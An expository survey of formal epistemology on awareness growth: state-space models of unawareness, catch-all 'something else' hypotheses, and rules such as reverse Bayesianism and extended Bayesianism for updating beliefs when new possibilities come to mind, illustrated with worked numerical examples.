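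Sometimes a person becomes aware of a new possibility without learning anything they could condition on. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) describe a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, and learns nothing else. He may change his methods of proof and some of his beliefs, although he has not learned that any event has occurred. Halpern and Piermont treat learning that an unfamiliar claim is true as two changes, first becoming aware of the claim and then conditioning on it. Their agents can suspect that there are things they are unaware of. If an agent had given this suspicion a probability of 0, the model does not constrain its new beliefs. Halpern and Piermont compare this case to conditioning on an event of probability 0.

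### Why unawareness does not fit inside a standard space

In the usual kind of model, an outside observer cannot avoid this problem by using a large state space that contains both corridors and describing the agent as unaware of the longer one. Discovering the fifth cell would then be an event in the observer's space like any other, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such a model cannot represent the agent's unawareness.

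Economists model knowledge by giving a person, in each state, a set of states that she considers possible. She knows an event if it holds in all of them. One of the paper's examples is about Sherlock Holmes's companion, Dr Watson. A dog barks if a human intruder comes in the night, and a cat howls if the intruder is a dog. The three states are "human intruder", "dog intruder" and "no intruder". If either animal makes a noise, Watson correctly infers which kind of intruder came. If neither does, he fails to infer that there was no intruder and still considers all three states possible.

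On the quiet night, Watson seems to be unaware of a human intruder. He doesn't know that there is one, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't excluded the state in which the dog barks and he does know. The same is true at every further level, so we might define unawareness as a lack of knowledge at every level. But then "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is true only in the quiet state, which makes it the same event as "there is no intruder". Watson is aware of that event, since in every state he knows that he doesn't know it. He would therefore be unaware of a human intruder and yet aware of being unaware of one. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may know there is something she hasn't thought of, but not that she can know exactly what it is.

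They therefore require three things of unawareness.

- Plausibility: if you are unaware of an event, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
- KU introspection: you never know that you are unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: if you are unaware of an event, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add a condition called necessitation, which is that you know whatever is true in every state. Now suppose you are unaware of *E*. By AU introspection, you are unaware of the event "I am unaware of *E*". By plausibility, you don't know that you don't know this event. But by KU introspection, "I don't know that I am unaware of *E*" is true in every state. So there is something true in every state that you don't know, which contradicts necessitation. You are therefore never unaware of anything. If K(*E*) is the set of states in which you know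 *E*, and U(*E*) the set in which you are unaware of it, the proof fits on one line:

U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)) ⊆ not K(not K(U(*E*))) = not K(Ω) = the empty set.

Giving up necessitation isn't enough to allow real unawareness, because most models also assume monotonicity, which means that if *E* guarantees *F*, anyone who knows *E* knows *F*. Every event guarantees Ω, so a person who doesn't know Ω knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found that real unawareness is possible without either assumption, but in a strange form. In their example, which has three states, an agent in state *c* knows that the state is *a* or *c* but doesn't know that it is *a*, *b* or *c*. They rule this out with a weaker requirement, that anyone who is aware of a claim knows the obvious truths about it, for example that it implies itself. With this requirement, a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything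 and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace their negative result to using the same states as both the observer's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. An agent that has no idea of a fifth cell can't be working with states that specify whether there is one. They suggest adding subjective states, in which some claims are neither true nor false. Their small example has one real state and one subjective state, which is the real state as the agent sees it. The agent is unaware of any claim that is neither true nor false in the subjective state. They say the example marks the limit of their negative result, and they don't claim that it is a useful model of unawareness.

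*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds on this with a more general kind of state-space model, in which several people can be unaware of different things. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) also builds on it, but keeps the standard space and weakens necessitation instead.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that Dekel and colleagues' theorem does not support the title of the paper it appears in. The proof assumes that the three requirements hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues let the laws of logic fail in such states, so they can't simply assume that their own requirements hold there. Fritz and Lederman construct a standard model with three states in which all three requirements hold in the real state and the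 agent is still unaware of something. KU introspection fails in one of the other two states.

This is a good objection, but Fritz and Lederman also prove a theorem that needs assumptions only about the real state. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of *p* and of *q*, and that anyone who is aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*. Any event *E* is the same event as "*E* and Ω", where Ω is the whole space, so someone who is aware of *E* is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the impossible event, so she is also aware of the impossible event. The impossible event is the same event as "the impossible event and *F*", for any *F*, so she is aware of *F*. Anyone who is aware of at least one event is therefore aware of every event.

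Fritz and Lederman reply that "aware" can mean attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, or being able to process it, and that the first assumption doesn't hold for all of these. For example, you can attend to a whole without attending to each part. But the corridor agent lacks a concept, and an agent that can think "the corridor is dark and has five cells" can surely think "the corridor has five cells". The second theorem is hard to avoid for this kind of unawareness. Even if a standard model can represent unawareness, it only lets the observer describe the agent's situation. The agent's own probabilities still cover only the possibilities it has thought of.

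### Updating and acquiring

Wu makes a similar distinction in causal learning, between the domain that a modeller uses to describe a learner and the scheme that the learner itself understands. Bayesian models explain how someone becomes more confident that one event causes another, but David Hume also asked how people get the idea of a cause. Wu argues that updating can't answer this question because conditioning only changes the probabilities of a fixed collection of events. It doesn't add events to the collection or give them meaning.

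One of Wu's examples shows that matching probabilities don't prove that a learner has acquired an ability. A hidden rule either copies a digit, 0 or 1, or switches it to the other one. Two systems each start with a probability of 1/2 for each rule, see one example, become certain of the right rule and report it correctly when asked. One system also stores the rule in the part of its memory that controls how it handles new digits, so it gets every new digit right. The other leaves that memory set to "copy", so it gets new digits right only when the rule is "copy", which is half the time.

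Wu treats a theory-learning model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum as the strongest challenge. The model starts with a meaningless predicate and learns laws that make the predicate stand for an intervention, an action that changes something from outside. The language stays the same, but the meaning of one of its terms changes. Wu accepts that this is genuine learning, but attributes it to parts of the model other than the updating rule, such as its logical resources and its way of analysing perceptual input. A corridor agent with a blank term in its language might similarly learn to use that term for a fifth cell, if something in the agent's design connected the term to what it sees.

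Wu therefore claims only that updating is not enough to acquire a representation, and doesn't rule out Bayesian theories of how learners acquire one. A larger system may construct new expressions or extend its own domain, and Wu cites the "open-minded" Bayesianism of the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn, which explicitly allows for new hypotheses. Wu also accepts that a mathematically fixed space can contain resources that become available to the learner only later. In that case, the five-cell corridor would have been in the agent's space all along, and the agent would only have had to find it.

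## Can a "something else" hypothesis absorb new possibilities?

An agent could prepare for ideas it has not had yet by adding "something else" to its list of possibilities. This entry covers everything the stated alternatives leave out. Philosophers call it a catch-all, following a 1970 essay by Abner Shimony. If the method works, the set of possibilities never has to grow, because each new possibility was in the catch-all from the start.

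Suppose you had from the start given a probability of 0.45 to Jan being liberal, 0.27 to centrist, 0.18 to conservative and 0.1 to "something else". When you think of leftists, you can move 0.07 of the 0.1 to "leftist" and keep 0.03 for positions that still haven't occurred to you. The other three probabilities don't change, and the total is still 1. Adding "leftist" was an expansion when there was no catch-all, but here it is a refinement, because it splits an old state in two.

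### How probable is "something else"?

To use a catch-all, the agent needs to know how probable it is before the evidence comes in. The agent also needs the catch-all's likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Many philosophers think nobody can supply these numbers. Richard Bradley asks on what basis we could choose a probability for possibilities we know nothing about. Wesley Salmon worried most about the likelihood. If a catch-all is true, the true theory is one we don't take seriously or haven't thought of, and we can't calculate what such a theory would predict.

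The corridor agent's update depends heavily on the likelihood it assigns to its readings under "something else". Suppose it gives 0.9 to the four-cell corridor, with its unknown rate of failed steps, and 0.1 to "something else". Every run of four steps gives the readings middle, middle, middle, right end. Averaged over all the failure rates, the four-cell model gives the first run a probability of 0.1. The agent also needs a probability for this run under "something else", but it has no model to calculate one. It might treat all 81 possible sequences of four readings as equally likely, or guess a probability of one half.

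| Probability of each run under "something else" | Probability of "something else" after 1 run | After 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/81 | 1.4% | Less than one in a trillion |
| 1/2 | 36% | 99.97% |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but with 1/81 the agent becomes almost certain of a corridor that doesn't exist, and with 1/2 it becomes almost certain that it has missed something. In the long run, the agent comes to favour "something else" if that hypothesis gives the sequence a probability above about 21 per cent, which is what the best four-cell hypothesis gives it. The agent knows nothing that would help it decide whether to set the probability above or below that threshold.

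Romanovskiy argues that a "something else" hypothesis poses a more serious kind of difficulty than ordinary hypotheses do. Scientists often judge how plausible a theory is from its simplicity, scope and similar virtues, but they can't judge a theory's simplicity without knowing its content. Patrick Maher replied that we can still have opinions about future theories. For example, we may doubt that the next one will be simpler than any we have, or prefer to bet that it is false. Romanovskiy doubts that such opinions help much, since someone asked to bet on the seventh theory from now could sensibly refuse every bet.

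Romanovskiy accepts that the history of science gives us reason to expect that our deepest physical theories are wrong, and so to treat the catch-all as probable in that field. But he sees no similar basis for the origin of syphilis, where the stated hypotheses are that the disease was native to Europe, that it came from the Americas, or that it evolved from an ancestor that came from there. The catch-all's likelihood is also easier to find in some cases than in others. If the only stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she is not, and the likelihood of a positive test is the test's false-positive rate. But if it is the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, nobody can say how probable a given particle decay would be under all the theories that might replace it. Romanovskiy concludes that a fully general account should leave both the catch-all's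 prior probability and its likelihood indefinite, as the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn do in their open-minded Bayesianism.

John Earman also objected that new theories use up the probability reserved for the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth theory starts at about 0.0002. Earman thought such a theory would have little chance. The problem is less serious when a theory makes sharp predictions. If the five-cell corridor started at 0.0002 and the four-cell model had the rest, five runs would be enough to make the five-cell corridor more probable. A theory whose predictions differ only slightly from its rivals' would need much more evidence.

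### De Canson's defence

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) gives the most developed defence of the catch-all. In its example, a person receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. If she realises that the book might be a hardback or a paperback, or that poems may be in verse or in prose, everyone agrees that her old possibilities have split. But when she learns about short stories, the new possibility seems incompatible with all the old ones.

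De Canson defends what she calls orthodox Bayesianism, in which an agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and the agent updates by conditioning. Orthodox Bayesians also take probability 1 to mean absolute certainty and the whole space, Ω, to represent what is necessarily true. "Necessarily" can mean true as a matter of logic, true in every way the world could have been, or knowable without experience. What is necessary doesn't change when someone has a new idea, so Ω has to stay the same.

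1. Orthodox Bayesians must be able to describe the person who thinks of short stories.
2. To do this, they need a catch-all.
3. We should reject any approach that needs a catch-all.
4. So we should reject orthodox Bayesianism.

De Canson accepts the second step and rejects the third. Throughout the literature, she finds the third step defended on the grounds that we don't know a catch-all's content, so we can't tell how the evidence bears on it and therefore can't give it a probability. She replies that we can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content. If the book is from a friend who loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have failed has good reason to expect that the right one is still unwritten. In both cases, the possibility's unfamiliarity is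 part of the evidence for it.

She also doubts that critics can say what makes a catch-all unintelligible. The recipient can't list every book that is neither a novel nor poetry, but she can't list every novel either. She could recognise a book of the "neither" kind if she saw one, and could give an example, such as the nearest one. Some ordinary hypotheses are as hard to understand as any catch-all. A person with no training in physics might hear that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, and understand these no better than "something else". Ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess, since someone who has never discussed books with her friend may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems. If we had to give up every hypothesis whose probability is hard to judge, we would have to give up much of what Bayesians study.

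This is a good answer to the claim that a catch-all is defective by nature, but it doesn't help the corridor agent. The agents in de Canson's examples have relevant background knowledge, such as a friend's taste or a record of failed theories. The corridor agent has no experience of being wrong about corridors, so it has nothing similar to draw on. The difficulty is one of degree, but in a case like this it can still determine what the agent ends up believing.

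### Why orthodoxy already contains a catch-all

De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesians already have a catch-all, whereas critics usually assume that they add one to leave room for later discoveries. The propositions to which an agent gives probabilities must form a Boolean algebra, which means that they include the negation of each proposition, and "both" and "at least one" for any two. Someone who considers "novel" and "poems" therefore also has "novel or poems" and its negation, "neither novel nor poems". Since a book could be neither, this negation is the catch-all.

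On this view, "neither novel nor poems" is the same kind of proposition as "it will not rain". A Boolean algebra represents only how propositions are related by "and", "or" and "not", so nothing in it distinguishes properly understood propositions from mere remainders. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement, in which a person learns to tell apart possibilities she used to lump together. Someone who learns about prose poems splits "poems" into prose and verse, and someone who learns about short stories splits "something else" into "stories" and a smaller "something else". Orthodox Bayesians who think of propositions as sets of possible worlds can add that the worlds in which the book contains short stories were in her space all along.

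De Canson argues that if Ω represents everything that is possible, the catch-all follows. A person who rejects that reading of Ω can reject the conclusion. She says her argument doesn't directly affect critics who already reject orthodoxy for other reasons, but it does show that awareness growth doesn't give orthodox Bayesians a new reason to change their minds.

### What is the catch-all a remainder of?

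Steele and Stefánsson reject this reading. They argue that to understand "everything else", an agent would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones it has listed. But it can't describe some of those possibilities, and it isn't clear that the idea of a complete set is coherent. They accept that this objection could rule out too much, since people often have opinions about propositions they can't spell out. So they allow that an agent may have a catch-all but deny that rationality requires one.

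In their own model, a person's possibilities depend on which basic propositions she is aware of. A possibility marks each of these true or false. With "novel" and "poems" there are four ways to do this, and she keeps two, discarding as inconsistent those in which the book is both or neither. When she adds "stories", there are eight ways, and she keeps the three in which exactly one proposition is true. The old possibilities mark two propositions and the new ones mark three, so adding even one item to the list replaces the whole space, in their broad sense of "replace".

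The two accounts differ on which possibilities "the book is not a novel" includes. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, it corresponds at first only to the book being poems, and later to its being poems or short stories. On de Canson's view, it covered short stories all along. Betting seems to support her. If you bet that the book is not a novel and it turns out to be short stories, you win, even if you had never heard of short stories when you made the bet. But Steele and Stefánsson say that their model represents how things look to the agent, not what her propositions mean. They can agree that you won the bet while holding that you had not considered this way of winning it.

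There is also a betting argument that everyone needs a catch-all. Michael Strevens points out that if your probabilities for the stated hypotheses add up to 1, you should be willing to risk a fortune to win almost nothing on the claim that one of them is true. Romanovskiy replies with the example of Liudmila, who expects an anniversary dinner at an Indonesian, Surinamese or Italian restaurant. Offering her a bet that she loses if dinner is anywhere else makes her think of that possibility, so she can refuse. The offer gives her a reason to have a catch-all from then on, but it doesn't show that she was irrational before.

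Alternatively, only an outside observer might use the catch-all, describing the agent as implicitly giving it probability 0. Steele and Stefánsson see no need for this, since they want to describe the agent's own view and how it changes. Also, if the agent really gave the catch-all probability 0, splitting it would give "stories" probability 0 too, and conditioning could never raise it.

De Canson considers someone who is convinced that every book must be a novel or poems. This person has no "something else" proposition to refine, not even one with a probability of 0. De Canson says that this person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. De Canson treats this as a case of the old problem of logical omniscience, that orthodox Bayesians require agents to recognise every necessary truth and real people don't. She thinks the usual examples of awareness growth are different, because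 the people in them have overlooked an alternative without ruling it out. Replacing one set of possibilities with another, however, may often involve mistaking a contingent claim for a necessary one.

### Classical and relativistic time

Suppose lightning strikes two places 300 kilometres apart. In classical physics, the flash at one place came before, after or at the same time as the flash at the other, and the answer is the same for everyone. These three options seem to cover every logical possibility, so a classical physicist could reasonably have seen no reason to reserve any probability for "none of these".

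In special relativity, the order of the flashes can depend on how the observer is moving. If they are simultaneous for someone on the ground, they are 0.75 milliseconds apart for someone travelling from one place towards the other at 60% of the speed of light. For a passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second, the gap is about a tenth of a billionth of a second, which is why nobody had noticed the effect.

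If "the flashes were simultaneous" means that they were simultaneous for everyone, as a classical physicist would have assumed, then it is false in every relativistic state in which the observers disagree. De Canson can say that this old proposition survives in the new space as the set of classical states still in Ω, and that the relativistic states came out of "something else". But once the physicist accepts relativity, then in cases where the observers disagree he gives almost no probability to this set, to "before for everyone" or to "after for everyone", so he can't use the old propositions to say what happened.

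Alternatively, "simultaneous" might mean simultaneous for someone on the ground. That proposition corresponds to a set of relativistic states, so the physicist can keep using it. But in classical physics it was equivalent to "simultaneous for the traveller", so if one had a probability of 0.5, the other did too, and so did their conjunction. In relativity, they can't both be true of these flashes, and the old proposition doesn't determine which of the two should keep its name and probability. Old cell 3 of the corridor had the same problem.

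Some propositions survive the change much better. A claim about what instruments will show can keep its meaning when the account of time behind it changes. Steele and Stefánsson discuss the claim that the speed of light always measures 300,000 kilometres per second, however fast the investigator is moving. Physicists could consider this claim before they knew of special relativity, and the new theory changed how confident they were in it. Someone might insist that the theory made it a different proposition, but Steele and Stefánsson think it more natural to call it the same one.

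Neither account fully describes the change. On the refinement view, the old propositions persist, but the agent may have no use for them. Steele and Stefánsson's model only lets the agent add basic propositions, but it would be easier to adapt because it already builds the space from whatever basic propositions the agent has. In the adapted version, a physicist could drop "simultaneous" and add "simultaneous for an observer moving at a given speed". But the model would not determine how confident the physicist should be in the new propositions.

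Earman used special relativity to raise another objection to catch-alls. Much of the theory's probability came from older rivals by Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham, which assumed classical space and time. If those two had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and "something else" had 0.2, giving a new theory 0.15 from the catch-all would leave the older probabilities unchanged. Later evidence might lower them, but introducing the theory wouldn't. This is a problem for the rule that takes a new theory's probability only from the catch-all. A physicist could keep the catch-all and also revise the older probabilities, but he would need a reason for the revision that splitting the catch-all doesn't supply.

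### Planning for what you haven't thought of

A catch-all can still be useful to an agent before it has any idea what is inside. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson recommend a "subjective catch-all", which covers only the possibilities that an agent suspects it has left out. Their example is a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the necessary scale, and she expects side effects she can't name, so her table of outcomes has an extra column headed with question marks.

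Suppose she gives the outcomes she can list a total probability of 0.9, and thinks that if one of them happens, using the particles will be better by 5 units on average. If she still decides against using them, she must expect using them to be worse by more than 45 units if something unlisted happens, because 0.9 × 5 equals 0.1 × 45. So her choice shows something about her attitude to what she can't describe, but not how probable she thinks it is. If she gave the unlisted outcomes a probability of only 0.05, the same choice would mean she expected a loss of more than 95 units.

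Steele and Stefánsson point out that people reason like this all the time. Someone may go to a film festival hoping to discover a kind of film they have never heard of, and still compare this with staying at home. A person deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without imagining any in particular. This is close to de Canson's point that there is no sharp line between a catch-all and an ordinary vague proposition. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish the two by the reason for the vagueness. The cyclist leaves out details that don't matter to her, whereas the policy-maker expects the missing details to matter.

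A catch-all is much less useful for choosing particular actions. If the corridor agent becomes convinced that the truth is "something else", it can put off paying for wheel repairs and spend time exploring. But it has no transition matrix for "something else", so it can't predict where its next move will take it. Similarly, you might keep the receipt for Jan's present in case she holds a position you haven't thought of, but you can't choose a present to suit that position.

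### What depends on the choice

For some purposes, it makes no difference whether a model of an agent includes a catch-all. If you give probability 0.45 to Jan's being a liberal, 0.27 to a centrist, 0.18 to a conservative and 0.1 to "something else", then conditioning on one of the first three being true gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probabilities you had without a catch-all. The ratios between the three positions are the same, and so is any decision that assumes one of them is right. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the choice between their model and an objective catch-all depends partly on the model's purpose.

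The choice matters when something outside the list could affect the decision, as with the policy-maker and the particles. An agent without a catch-all acts as if the unlisted outcomes could not happen. There is also disagreement about whether such an agent can be rational. An orthodox Bayesian has to say that a person who takes an incomplete list to be complete is making a mistake, while Steele and Stefánsson allow that a rational agent can be unaware that she is unaware of anything. In the case of time, the disagreement is about whether the physicist's old beliefs were about some of the same states as his new ones.

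The dispute doesn't change what conditioning can do. On the refinement view, you already had a probability for everything outside your list, but conditioning on evidence doesn't divide up that probability or give you the idea of a leftist. Once you have the idea, you still have to choose how much of the 0.1 to move to it, just as you had to choose how to divide "liberal" between its two kinds.

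## Is there a rule for beliefs when the space changes?

Conditioning takes an agent's old probabilities and its evidence and gives exactly one set of new probabilities. When you first think of leftists, there is no such calculation for what you should believe about Jan. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation called reverse Bayesianism, which says that becoming aware of new possibilities should leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged.

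### Keeping the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson state the rule in a general form in order to test it. Let P be your probabilities before your awareness grows and P⁺ your probabilities afterwards. For any two basic propositions *A* and *B* that exclude each other and had positive probability,

P(*A*) / P(*B*) = P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*).

A basic proposition is a simple claim without "not", "and" or "or". If the rule weren't limited to basic propositions, it would also apply to the pair *A* and "not *A*". Their probabilities always add up to 1, so keeping their ratio the same would keep both probabilities the same, and no old probability could shrink to make room for a new possibility.

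Suppose your local cinema shows one foreign film each evening. You think tonight's film is French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, and that German is twice as likely as French. Then you realize it might also be a drama. Under the rule, German must still be twice as likely as French. If you thought thrillers and comedies equally likely in both languages, and you give drama a probability of 1/4, these numbers satisfy the rule.

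| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, before | 1/3 | 1/3 | none | 2/3 |
| German, after | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| French, before | 1/6 | 1/6 | none | 1/3 |
| French, after | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

This result depends on the table's assumption that German dramas are also twice as likely as French ones. Steele and Stefánsson find the result intuitive at first sight, since the thought of dramas seems to have no bearing on the film's language. But if you believe that four out of five dramas at this cinema are French, the probability of "German" falls from 0.67 to 0.55, although you have learned nothing about tonight's film.

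Defenders of the rule mostly had narrower cases in mind. In Karni and Vierø's model, new states are necessarily incompatible with the old ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider rival scientific theories, only one of which can be true. Other possibilities are compatible, since a film that can't be both a drama and a thriller can still be a drama in German. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be right in the narrower cases, and ask whether it holds in general.

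The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Statisticians who study the discovery of new species have formulas for this, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022) relates them to reverse Bayesianism. Suppose you have made *T* observations and seen *k* different kinds of thing. One well-known formula gives the next observation a probability of (α*k* + θ) / (*T* + θ) of being a new kind, and (*n* − α) / (*T* + θ) of being a kind you have seen *n* times. A higher θ means you expect more novelty at the start, and a higher α means each kind you have already seen adds more to the probability of a new one.

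With α = 0 and θ = 1, this is a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. If you have seen six thrillers and four comedies, the probability that the next film is a thriller is 6/11, that it is a comedy 4/11, and that it belongs to a new genre 1/11. If the next film is a drama, the probabilities become 6/12 for a thriller, 4/12 for a comedy, 1/12 for a drama and 1/12 for a new genre. The ratio of thriller to comedy is still 3 to 2.

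Schipper shows that the general formula always keeps such ratios unchanged, but that some other reasonable ways of predicting novelty do not. The formula suits a long series of similar observations whose order doesn't matter, which a physicist hearing of special relativity for the first time doesn't have.

### When the ratios should change

Sometimes a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In the speed-of-light case, special relativity raised the probability of one old claim and lowered the probability of its rival, which changed the ratio of the two probabilities.

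Steele and Stefánsson also give an everyday example. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. You now think an affair is less likely relative to friendship, although you had considered both from the start.

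Some invented numbers show why the ratio changes. Suppose you first gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9. You thought what you saw had a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair, but only 0.01 if they were friends, because you could think of hardly any innocent reason for the lie. Conditioning then gives an affair a probability of 0.85. Once you think of the party, you raise the 0.01 to 0.1, and the probability of an affair becomes 0.36. You had conditioned correctly the first time, but the 0.01 was too low because you hadn't thought of the party.

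These are expansions, but Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of refinement. You realise that a film's language can be easy or hard to follow. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. This makes you more confident that tonight's film is a thriller. For example, if "easy" has a probability of 0.8, and "thriller" has a probability of 0.7 among easy films and 0.2 among hard ones, the probability of "thriller" is now 0.6. If it was 0.5 before, the ratio of "thriller" to "comedy" has changed from 1:1 to 3:2.

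A defender of the rule might say that you already knew about the owner, so you should have expected a simple film, and you are only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had not considered that a film can be simple in its language. You had most of what you needed for the inference, but you could not complete it without the new distinction.

### Growing first and updating afterwards

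Another way to save the rule is to divide each episode into two stages. First your awareness grows and the ratios stay the same. Then you learn something, and an ordinary update changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the second stage would be a spontaneous change of mind that is hard to justify.

The example of the easy film supports them. At the end of the first stage, "thriller" would still have a probability of 0.5, and you would need some evidence to raise it to 0.6. The only candidate is that the owner is simple-minded, but if you were already certain of that, conditioning on it again would change nothing.

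They then consider a weaker rule, which they call Awareness Rigidity. Let *T*\* be the smallest event in the new space that corresponds to the whole of the old space. For any old proposition *A*,

P⁺(*A* | *T*\*) = P(*A*).

Under the weaker rule, if you set aside the new possibilities, your beliefs should be what they were before. When you think of dramas, *T*\* is "thriller or comedy". If most dramas are French, the probability of "German" falls to 0.55, but its probability given "thriller or comedy" is still 2/3. The surprise party example also satisfies the rule, since the probability of an affair, given that there is no party, is still 0.85. The weaker rule therefore allows changes that reverse Bayesianism forbids.

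The weaker rule fails under refinement. Splitting films into easy and hard adds nothing outside the old space, so *T*\* is the whole new space, with probability 1. The rule then reduces to P⁺(*A*) = P(*A*), so the probability of "thriller" must stay at 0.5. The rule would also forbid Pettigrew's move from a probability of 1/3 for each of three political positions to 1/4 for each of four.

Steele and Stefánsson's explanation is that the new distinction changes all the possibilities that make up "thriller", so no clear line separates the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. They leave open whether a rational agent could break Awareness Rigidity in a case of expansion. The dispute over catch-alls matters here because, if all awareness growth is refinement, as de Canson argues, Awareness Rigidity would keep every old probability fixed whenever anyone had a new idea.

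The two-stage approach works better when some evidence arrives with the new possibility. The economist Evan Piermont gives a rule for this in *Unforeseen Evidence*. For example, a patient knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient can't condition on this, because he had no probability for C2. Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first extends his old probabilities to the finer space, keeping the totals for A, B and C the same, and then conditions on the test results.

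| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extending | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After conditioning | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

The rule does not give a unique answer, because the patient could have divided C differently. Depending on the division, the probability of A ends up between 1/2 and 2/3. Still, A stays twice as likely as B, and C can't become more probable. If the evidence rules nothing out, the second step changes nothing and the rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

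Piermont also proves that however many times an agent refines its space and conditions on new information, a single probability distribution over the finest space would have led to the same beliefs by conditioning alone. In hindsight, the whole history can therefore be described as ordinary learning. The result requires that the agent never learn something it had considered impossible.

But the rule allows almost any change in belief when the evidence concerns a wholly new dimension. Suppose you learn that films can be easy or hard to follow, and that tonight's film is easy. Every old possibility, such as "French thriller", could be either easy or hard. You can extend your probabilities so that nearly all easy films are thrillers, or so that nearly all are comedies. Conditioning on "easy" can then move the probability of "thriller" from 0.5 to any value between 0 and 1. Piermont compares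 such evidence to a paradigm shift, and thinks it right that the choice depends on what the agent knows about the subject.

Piermont accepts that a new idea can sometimes change beliefs without further evidence. In his example, a card player thinks her opponent is probably irrational, because his moves make no sense under the rules she knows. When she discovers that the game has two variants, she thinks it more likely that he is playing sensibly by the other set of rules. Her discovery rules nothing out, so extended Bayesianism would require her to keep believing that he is probably irrational.

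### The tenant and the coin

Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that have the same form but seem to need different answers.

In one counterexample to reverse Bayesianism, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, the landlord must stay as probable as Bob and as probable as "a tenant". Bob and "a tenant" must then be equally probable, so the other tenant gets a probability of 0.

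In the second case, you are about to see someone toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The same reasoning gives Stonehenge a probability of 0.

We need to give the new possibility some probability in both cases, but we should take it from different existing possibilities in each. For the singer, you might reasonably move to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant. The landlord is then still as likely as Bob, but "a tenant" has become more likely than the landlord. For the coin, you might move to 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. Heads is then still as likely as tails, but the lion has become less likely than heads.

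An early version of Steele and Stefánsson's paper limited the rule to pairs of propositions to which the new proposition was irrelevant as evidence, in a sense they defined. Mahtani shows that this restricted rule gives the right answer for the singer, but makes you more confident that a fair coin will land tails once you hear about Stonehenge. The old probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases, so she doesn't see how any formal restriction could give the right answer in both.

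Mahtani concludes that the old probabilities leave out something about the agent. Suppose the singer shouts something that makes it obvious there is another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if you have never visited the flat, but astonished if Bob and his landlord are close friends and you have often stayed with them. Mahtani argues that you must therefore have had some attitude to the possibility of another tenant before you consciously thought of it, perhaps even a probability. If so, some apparent awareness growth may be ordinary conditioning on whatever prompted the thought, such as the tone of the singing. She doesn't claim that this covers radically new concepts, so it may not help a physicist who has just heard of special relativity.

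The difference may have a simpler explanation. You gave heads 0.5 because the coin is fair, whatever picture is on the other side. You gave the landlord 0.5 because you could think of two people who might be singing, and a third possible singer undermines that reason. A rule that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish the two cases, because both are 0.5.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the problem differently from the earlier two-stage reply. In the first stage, awareness revision, the agent works out which propositions in the new space are the same as which in the old one. In the second, belief extension, the agent assigns probabilities to the propositions in the new space, and a rule such as reverse Bayesianism applies only at this stage. Roussos argues that the rule, reformulated this way, can deal with cases like Mahtani's.

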